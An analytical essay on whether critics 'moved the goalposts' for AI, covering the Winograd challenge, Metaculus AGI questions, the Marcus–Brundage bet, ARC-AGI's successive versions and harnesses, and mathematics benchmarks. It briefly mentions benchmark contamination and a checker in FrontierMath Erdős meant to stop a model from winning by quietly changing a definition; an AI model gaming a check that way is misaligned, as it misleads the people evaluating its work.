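The Winograd Schema Challenge lasted eight years. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than guessing scored 57.1% in 2018, and a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1% in 2019. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) called their review *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the test.

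RoBERTa reached 90% on the original test after extra training on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems. An algorithm had filtered out WinoGrande problems that word associations gave away. On the remaining problems, the best model scored 79% and people scored 94%. So a model that matched people on the original test fell well behind them once the shortcuts were gone. No one believed that RoBERTa, which couldn't hold a conversation, was thinking in Levesque's full sense. As with chess, there was independent evidence that the test had a high false-pass rate, so it deserved to be demoted.

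That evidence concerns models from 2019, so critics of today's models need newer evidence. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, which made the explanation that models only exploit word associations much weaker.

### The AI effect

People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, many critics said "that's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, people stop finding it magical and call it just a computation. Hofstadter described the effect in the same 1979 book as his chess forecast, crediting the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the "theorem" that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

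The critics in McCorduck's chorus were right about checkers, and also about Deep Blue and RoBERTa if they meant that these systems lacked general intelligence. People often cite the AI effect to accuse sceptics of changing their criteria after a system succeeds. But a record of correctly doubting narrow systems is no reason to dismiss the next doubt, even though it doesn't prove that doubt correct.

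The accusation also tends to treat sceptics as one person. If one critic said in 1980 that machines would never win at chess, and another said in 2020 that they would never write a good essay, neither has changed their criterion. To show that someone did, we need that person's criterion from before the result and from after it. Both are on record for Hofstadter, and he gave a good reason for the change.

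Some sceptics have surely rejected a test only because a machine passed it, but we can't identify them unless they wrote down their original criterion.

### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February, argued that it does. Their article opens with Turing's game and the March 2025 result, as the copy of its first paragraphs in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) shows. (Leon Bergen, one of its four authors, is a different person from the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing test.) They assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General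 Intelligence Here?*

They also criticise hypotheses that are revised after each new success so that the predicted failure is always just beyond what machines can currently do, and call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The criticism is close to Lakatos's complaint about degenerating research programmes. It fairly describes anyone who has revised their claims in this way, but not a critic who has rejected the Turing test since 1981.

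Chen and colleagues decided to rely on Turing's criterion after a model had passed it, although Turing stated it 75 years before the result. They had many other old proposals to choose from. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists several, including the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, the Wozniak Coffee Test and the Nilsson Employment Test. Someone who can pick whichever old test a model has passed is in much the same position as the enthusiast with 20 exams. Chen and colleagues could reply that Turing's test is the oldest and most famous of these, so they hardly had to search for it, and that they also rely on the wide range of other things models can do. Both replies reduce the problem, but the argument then depends mostly on that range of abilities.

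*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post from the same week, objects mainly to the question itself, but also to the article's slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A flexible, competent system might count as generally intelligent without meeting the stricter definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

Another published reply is that we shouldn't compare people and models as two black boxes judged by their outputs. On this view, human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which we get the concept, whereas engineers built language models to predict text and know the principles on which they operate. This objection isn't retroactive, since it would apply whatever a model scored, but for the same reason no score could count in a model's favour. Deep Blue's designers could explain how it chose moves, which helped settle what its victory meant. Knowing that a language model learned by predicting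 text explains much less about how it now reaches an answer.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and later see how accurate they were. In January 2020 it opened a question by Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It requires one system that can do all of the following:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that last ran in 2019.
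2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as WinoGrande.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

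In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

That count is too generous, because the three passes came from three different models and the question requires a single model. GPT-3 reached about 90% on the original Winograd items but only about 78% on WinoGrande. GPT-4 almost certainly had more than ten SAT exams in its training data. Later models could probably meet the first three conditions on ability, but the SAT rule would still disqualify nearly any model trained on a large part of the web. The rule's author meant it to guard against contamination, but it now excludes capable systems for reasons mostly unrelated to their ability.

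The forecasts reflect such details as well as progress in AI. An early snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a median date of 2026. By late October 2025 the median had slipped to October 2027, even though models had improved. One plausible reason is that companies have little to gain from training a model on *Montezuma's Revenge* under these rules.

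A second question, on the first "general" AI system, has harder criteria. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, lists four. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions meant to expose it as a machine. It must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and score 90% on interview-level programming problems. The median forecast on 15 March was September 2032, nine months earlier than the October forecast.

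That date, which some people quote as a forecast of AGI, depends partly on when a robot can assemble a model car. A system could do every office job and still fail the test because its robot made a mistake in the assembly. Others worry that the conditions are too easy. A small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the creator of the system that meets them would not call it AGI.

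Both questions can also resolve on a developer's "confident credible statement" that its system meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote (Metaculus, 2023). Brockman's remark in September that OpenAI had reached AGI settles neither question, because he didn't say that Astra met these conditions. A company that did say so would be judging its own product, so the vote is an important safeguard.

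### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. AI must be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027 for Brundage to win. Four are tasks Marcus and Brundage might expect ordinary adults to do, two need expert ability, and four approach the limits of the most proficient people.

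| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
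| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The first two groups contain only six tasks, so Brundage also needs at least two of the last four to win. He gave Marcus odds of ten to one, with Brundage donating $20,000 to charity if he loses and Marcus donating $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, the bet makes financial sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. An early group of 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

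The terms avoid the Atari problem. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. The system can be tailored to a task to some extent, but ten separate systems wouldn't count. A panel that both men agree on will decide, with broad discretion. The two men have softened the mathematics task after other people raised concerns. It now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers whose proofs rely mainly on results already in computer-readable libraries. This changed the criterion, but they did it openly and because the task had a flaw.

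The bet was still open in late 2026, and it is unclear how many of the tasks Marcus himself thought AI had achieved. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, his post on the model's launch, he wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. The line is quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread. A few days later, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a summary on the anonymous site 0dev, reported that he credited Astra with one or two. His own words are better evidence of his view, but zero seems low for a list that includes answering questions about a novel.

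Some of the harder tasks also look closer than they did in 2024. AGI Society notes that, within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had helped to formalise and verify the proof. Formalising one proof does not show that a model can formalise 20 from different fields. The judges would also have to decide whether solving a famous mathematical problem counts as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, and how much human involvement is too much. Such judgements are hard even for the person who wrote the criterion. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) reviewed her January forecasts and found more ambiguity than she had assumed in one about AI getting a paper into a top mathematics journal.

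The sharpest dispute so far is about what the tasks measure. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and pointed to the ten tasks. The consultancy Forrester replied, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that Marcus was moving the goalposts for AGI towards superintelligence.

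The charge is wrong about timing, since Marcus and Brundage published the tasks 20 months before Astra. But Marcus had also helped to write a separate definition of AGI, and Forrester complains that he switched from that definition to the harder list. Someone who has published two criteria can still choose between them after seeing a result. Forrester is also right that several tasks are far beyond most people. Very few people can write a Pulitzer-calibre book, and even fewer could also make a Nobel-calibre discovery.

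This makes the bet much stronger evidence if Brundage wins than if he loses. Suppose a system with ordinary human-level general intelligence had a 20% chance of managing eight tasks, and a system without it had a 1% chance. Success would multiply the odds of general intelligence by 20, raising a 10% starting estimate to about 69%. Failure would multiply the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81, lowering the same estimate to about 8%. Marcus and Brundage seem to have recognized this at least in part, since they agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality but made no such agreement about seven.

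## ARC-AGI: a test replaced after each success

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began in 2019. He and his colleagues have replaced the test twice, each time after machines did well on the old one, and are now building a fourth version. This looks like a clear case of sceptics moving the goalposts, but the charge is easier to check here than for chess or the Turing test because the group publishes its scores, its costs and its reasons for each change.

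### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet, then an engineer at Google, set out the idea behind the series in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled with enough training data or hand-written rules. A Go program that has played millions of games against itself can beat every person alive and still be a very slow learner. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it needed. If one student reaches a certain standard at chess in a month and another takes ten years, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

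The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis from September 2026, similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, as efficiently as they do. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by economically valuable work. A company could spend enormous sums training a system on every existing job, and the system might meet the charter's definition but not ARC Prize's, because it could still be very bad at learning a new job.

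### Coloured grids

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two versions. Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, usually three. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours. The test taker works out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then applies it to a new input, with two attempts allowed. In a simple invented example, each input shows a closed loop of green cells, and each output shows the same loop filled with yellow. The new input has two closed loops and one with a gap, so the right answer fills the first two and leaves the third unfilled.

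Every task has a different rule. The tasks assume only knowledge that most children have by age four, such as the idea of an object, or of inside and outside. Two people who tried the private tasks of version 1 scored 97% and 98%.

Machines did badly on ARC-AGI for years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on the test's third version, the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did little better, even as they mastered many other exams. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% by training a network further on each puzzle's examples during the test.

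In December 2024, the foundation announced results for OpenAI's o3, an early model that worked through a problem at length before answering. It scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. In the same announcement, Chollet wrote that o3 wasn't AGI, and that early data suggested it might score under 30% on the version he was still preparing. That version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and in May o3 scored about 3% on it.

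Version 2 kept the grids but required test takers to combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People need about 300 seconds for an average task, up from 30 in version 1. The foundation tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the tasks that at least two people solved.

| Date | System | Score on version 2 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | about 3% | |
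| November 2025 | Winner of the 2025 competition | 24% | Offline, $0.20 a task |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 a task |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 a task |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | |
| December 2026 | Winner of the 2026 competition | 91.25% | Offline |

The scores from June and November 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* also shows that models have saturated version 1, with ten of those listed since June sharing the top score of 98.5%. The competition result is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen's system won, and three other teams also passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize.

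Some much simpler systems have also scored surprisingly well, which matters for the false-pass rate. Chollet and colleagues report that a network with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. Another, with 76,000 parameters and no training before it saw each puzzle, scored 20% on version 1. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. Nobody would call these systems generally intelligent, so a score of 20% or 40% is weak evidence of general ability, but they give much less reason to dismiss a score of 95%.

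### Practice on similar puzzles

The foundation keeps its official test puzzles private, but it doubts this is still enough. A language model receives the grids as arrays of digits from 0 to 9, which people see on a screen as colours, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, but the model's reasoning included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. They can't tell whether this happened by accident, or how much it raised the score.

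They also explain how a developer could prepare a model without seeing the private puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats this millions of times. The model has then practised on puzzles that closely resemble most of the private ones. In an interview with Fast Company, quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet called this kind of preparation "preemptive brute forcing".

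The colour names are good evidence that the model knew the format, but weak evidence that its score was inflated. The foundation published 400 training tasks so that test takers could learn the format, and anyone who reads them on a screen learns the colours too. The close similarity between the public and private puzzles is a stronger reason to suspect inflation. If a model has practised on enough similar puzzles, a high score shows skill at them, which Chollet set out to distinguish from intelligence in 2019. A more direct check is to alter the puzzles and see whether the score falls.

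### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player must learn by trial and error what the guards do and how to win. Later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones.

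The designers tried to make the private games unlike the 25 public ones, so that practicing on the public games would help less. They use 55 of the private games to test commercial models and reserve another 55 for the competition.

A player's score depends on the number of actions used. For each level that the player completes,

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the player's number of actions. A model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%. One that needs 100 would get 1%, although in practice the foundation stops a model after about five times the human number. The cap of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from distorting the total.

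Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which total 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice the baseline number of actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It has completed 80% of the levels, but its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. The score for a game also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 ÷ 15. The total score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

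The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, whom the foundation paid to play in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This leaves out people who got stuck, so the baseline describes a player somewhat more capable than the average person.

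ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people in ten finished each game, and a typical person playing all of them would score less. The 0.26% is an average of squared efficiencies, weighted towards the hardest levels. Models were much worse than people at these games, but the comparison makes the gap look larger than it was. Early critics also complained that the baseline was the second-fastest person on each level. The foundation's paper, dated 20 April, uses the median.

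### What the harness changes

Google's Gemini led the launch-day scores in Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026) with 0.37%, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led in the April paper with 0.50%. Differences this small mean little. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. At the start of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,098 and 99.9% in one that cost $18,817.

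Both runs used the same model but different harnesses. The foundation's standard harness shows the model the game and prompts it for an action. It carries the model's written reply over to the next turn, so the model can use it for notes, but discards any hidden reasoning behind it. OpenAI's harness, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, keeps that hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

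Memory seems to have been Astra's main limitation. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the foundation let it do. In OpenAI's harness, it ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at full effort.

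Earlier, in July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of the same two changes, retained reasoning and condensed history, on GPT-5.6. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the foundation's leaderboard had got past the first.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
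|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness also changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points in the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead when each model runs in its developer's software.

The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and it believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. It uses the provider's harness to measure how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% on the provider's harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. TNW did too, but its later article gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a rise of about 55 points in eight weeks.

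The 99.9% deserves weight even though it needed a harness. The designers originally worried about harnesses that contain strategies for particular games. In their tests, a harness from a Duke University team raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's harness contains no such strategies, and it worked on games the public had never seen. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so OpenAI's harness is arguably the fairer of the two for a comparison with people.

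Custom software can still make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a compressed open model that ran offline on a single graphics card for nine hours. It scored 75.56% on version 3's public leaderboard, higher than Astra's score in the standard harness, though the two may not have played the same games. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough. A score in the seventies may therefore depend as much on a team's engineering as on the underlying model.

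### Fewer actions than people

Before the launch, the designers expected action efficiency to distinguish humans from AI, because they thought even an AI that could finish a game would have to explore far more than a person. In the foundation's run of Astra at maximum effort in OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation concedes that the expectation was wrong for leading models. Once these models work out a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people do.

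This is better evidence than most benchmark results. The April paper had defined beating the test as matching human action efficiency on games new to the system, and Astra did so five months later. The result also contradicted the predictions of the people who reported it. However, the paper's plan for official scores excluded special harnesses, and Astra fell well short under those conditions.

Astra's notes also suggest that it worked out the rules rather than just stumbling on solutions. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which recorded successive changes to two moving parts. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this, having argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

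Chollet's definition requires human efficiency but doesn't specify the resource, so whether Astra meets it depends on which resource one counts. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra used about half as many actions as people but cost about 27 times as much. The cost ratio may fall, since the price of running a given level of AI tends to drop quickly.

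Earlier practice is a harder problem, because the formula counts every action from the first move but doesn't account for what the model learned before it. Chollet's original definition took past experience into account, because a system that has played thousands of similar games should need few moves in the next one. People also bring a lifetime of experience, often including video games. The private games reduce this worry but don't remove it, since a developer could generate look-alike games for version 3 as easily as look-alike puzzles for version 2.

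### Did the goalposts move?

Soon after version 3 came out, a commenter in the forum thread quoted above predicted that models would start scoring high, believers would take this as proof that AGI was seconds away, and cynics would scoff. The commenter also expected Chollet to say that the companies had gamed the test, and then to release ARC-AGI-4. Much of this has happened, and a fourth version is on the way. However, the foundation described Astra's result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a major milestone, not as gaming.

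Replacing a test is different from changing a criterion. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed much the same since 2019, and each version of the test is meant to find where machines still fall short of it. The April paper calls the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target" and says the benchmark will need new versions as AI improves. In September the foundation recalled having made clear at the launch that saturating version 3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Knoop wrote of Astra, as quoted by TNW, that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The charge that the criterion was chosen after a model succeeded therefore mostly fails.

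One rule did change after people had seen results. The April paper said that the official leaderboard would not use a harness. In September, five weeks after OpenAI's post about its two settings, the foundation also began to report scores from providers' harnesses. This change helped the models, which is the opposite of what the foundation's critics would expect. There was also a decent reason for it, since the April paper had already predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in companies' own products.

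The foundation can also defend treating failure as more informative than success. As an invented example, suppose a system with general intelligence would pass version 3 with probability 0.99, and a system without it would pass with probability 0.3. A pass then multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 3.3, while a fail divides them by 70. It would be consistent to say in March that models were far from AGI because they failed, and in September that passing didn't prove they had reached it. In the bet between Marcus and Brundage, success is more informative than failure, because most people would fail.

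But a pass should still be evidence of something. According to the paper, the official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence. Someone who took that at face value would have concluded in March that the models were far from that level, and by September that they had reached it. The foundation now stresses that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow scope, fixed rules and closed-ended goals. That was equally true in March, when the announcement set 0.26% beside 100% with no such warning. The name ARC-AGI also encourages people to think that passing the test means AGI.

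### The criterion of no remaining gap

In the December 2024 announcement about o3, Chollet proposed a criterion for AGI that doesn't rely on any single test. He wrote that we'll know AGI is here when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". He published this alongside o3's success on version 1, so the criterion was fixed in advance for every later model but not for o3.

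A single task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for the best AI is enough to show that AGI in this sense hasn't arrived, and in March 2026 the foundation had 135 such tasks. If designers search for such a task and find nothing, they still can't be sure that none exists, because no finite search can prove that. Popper thought scientific theories were in the same position, since observations could refute them but never prove them, and scientists still work with them. The claim that AGI has arrived could likewise gain some credibility by surviving serious attempts to refute it.

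Unless somebody says in advance what counts as a serious attempt, a sceptic can always claim that a task easy for people and hard for AI has yet to be found. The ARC Prize Foundation could announce, for example, that five independent teams would each have six months and a fixed budget to build a test that most untrained adults pass and leading models fail. It would also have to settle the harness, the pass marks for "easy" and "hard", and whether tasks that need a body are allowed. If tying a shoelace counts, the criterion depends on progress in robotics as much as on intelligence.

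The criterion may also be too strict. A colour-blind person can't do some tasks that most people find trivial, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A future AI might likewise have a few odd blind spots that a designer could keep turning into tests, while it did nearly everything else as well as people or better. Those blind spots would be weak evidence against general intelligence, while a gap in something as broad as learning from experience would be much stronger evidence. It therefore matters what the remaining tasks have in common.

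The effort needed to keep finding gaps is more informative than whether any can still be found. If the threshold is 85%, version 1 lasted about five years, until o3's expensive run in December 2024, and version 2 lasted less than 15 months. Version 3 lasted just over five months if we count Astra's run in OpenAI's harness, but the best score in the standard harness is still only 81.2%. Over the same period the tests became harder to make. For version 3 the foundation set up its own game studio and tried out 414 candidate games on the public. Three versions are too few to extrapolate from, and companies focus on the test much more now than they did in 2019. Still, we would expect this pattern if finding new gaps were becoming impossible.

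### Chollet's forecast and the fourth version

Chollet has long doubted that language models would lead to general intelligence. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. In January 2026 he and his colleagues said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations were still "firmly within the realm of science fiction". By April the foundation described such machines as "still well outside our reach". After Astra, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

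He can fairly say that part of his older view still holds. The April paper reports that language models without an added reasoning stage still do poorly on version 1, seven years after it came out. But the systems that beat all three versions were developed from language models, and they beat them sooner than he expected, so he was right to change his forecast.

The January and April papers also claim that today's models, unlike people, reason well only in areas where they have plenty of background knowledge and a way to check their answers. If so, models should do badly at first on version 4, as they did on versions 2 and 3, because the format will be new. A good start would be strong evidence against the claim, but a poor start would support it only modestly, because the designers look for tasks that are hard for current models.

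The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that can't be solved with known ideas alone. Most people rarely come up with an idea that is new to the world. Version 4 will fit the criterion Chollet set in 2024 if its tasks require small acts of invention that ordinary people manage easily. If they require originality that only a few scientists have, models could fail the test even after closing the gap Chollet described, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be much harder to answer.

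## Mathematics problems as evidence of superintelligence

Mathematics already has tests that call for originality, in the form of lists of unsolved problems, as well as exams with known answers. AI systems did well on both in 2025 and 2026, and many people took this as a sign that superintelligence was close. How much these successes prove depends partly on what people settled beforehand. Exam writers set both the questions and the answers in advance, while people who list open problems set only the questions. When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, outsiders often learn only then that the model was working on it.

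### Exams with known answers

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six problems for secondary-school students. In 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on that year's problems. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

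The olympiad is well protected against leaks because the organisers choose new problems every year, but research requires more than solving such problems. *AI and Math State of the Art*, a briefing on the field, points out that olympiad problems are bounded and have answers with a familiar structure, whereas a researcher also has to interpret the problem and work out how it relates to the existing literature.

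The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be much harder. Its top level, Tier 4, has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two are public, and Epoch AI tests models on the other 48. The best model scored about 5% at launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

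Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores came from corrections to the test. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, after which all scores rose. But on the corrected Tier 4 problems, scores still rose from about 75% for GPT-5.5 to 97.6% for Astra.

GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, can't see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 11 of those 20 problems and 7 of the 28 that OpenAI can see. If a leak had raised its score, it would have done better on the 28.

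Astra's score is good evidence that it can solve problems that would take a specialist weeks, as long as someone has already solved them. In the same month, Epoch AI reported that a pre-release version of the model had tried 68 problems that nobody had solved, and solved 3% of them.

### Lists chosen before the attempt

The First Proof project falls between an exam and a list of open problems. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their own research but whose solutions they have never posted online, so a model can't have read the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in the first batch and published its attempts. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their contributors solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

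For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Fields medallist Terence Tao reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This result combines all four systems, so each may have solved fewer than seven.

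The 68 problems on the list are among the many hundreds that Paul Erdős posed before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, and AI companies and hobbyists have used them as an informal benchmark. Bloom had criticised this practice. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known methods. In August 2026 Bloom went through the 652 problems still open and chose the ones he thought most interesting and apparently difficult. He included only problems whose solution, if a person found it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

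Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how the test works:

1. The model receives a conjecture written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.
2. It has to prove either the conjecture or its opposite. It works without human guidance for up to 72 hours and $300.
3. It has no internet access, but it has mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.
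4. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the statement given and adds no assumptions. This stops a model from winning by, say, quietly changing a definition.

Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none. Each solution actually cost about $10,000 once the 66 failed attempts are included.

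Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but the researchers didn't count it because the solution cost $405, over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI had metered its spending at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. The third problem was the most famous of the three. In 1931, Erdős asked about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of *n* numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. Excluding such a well-known problem because of a budget rule is good evidence that the researchers weren't adjusting the criterion to suit the result.

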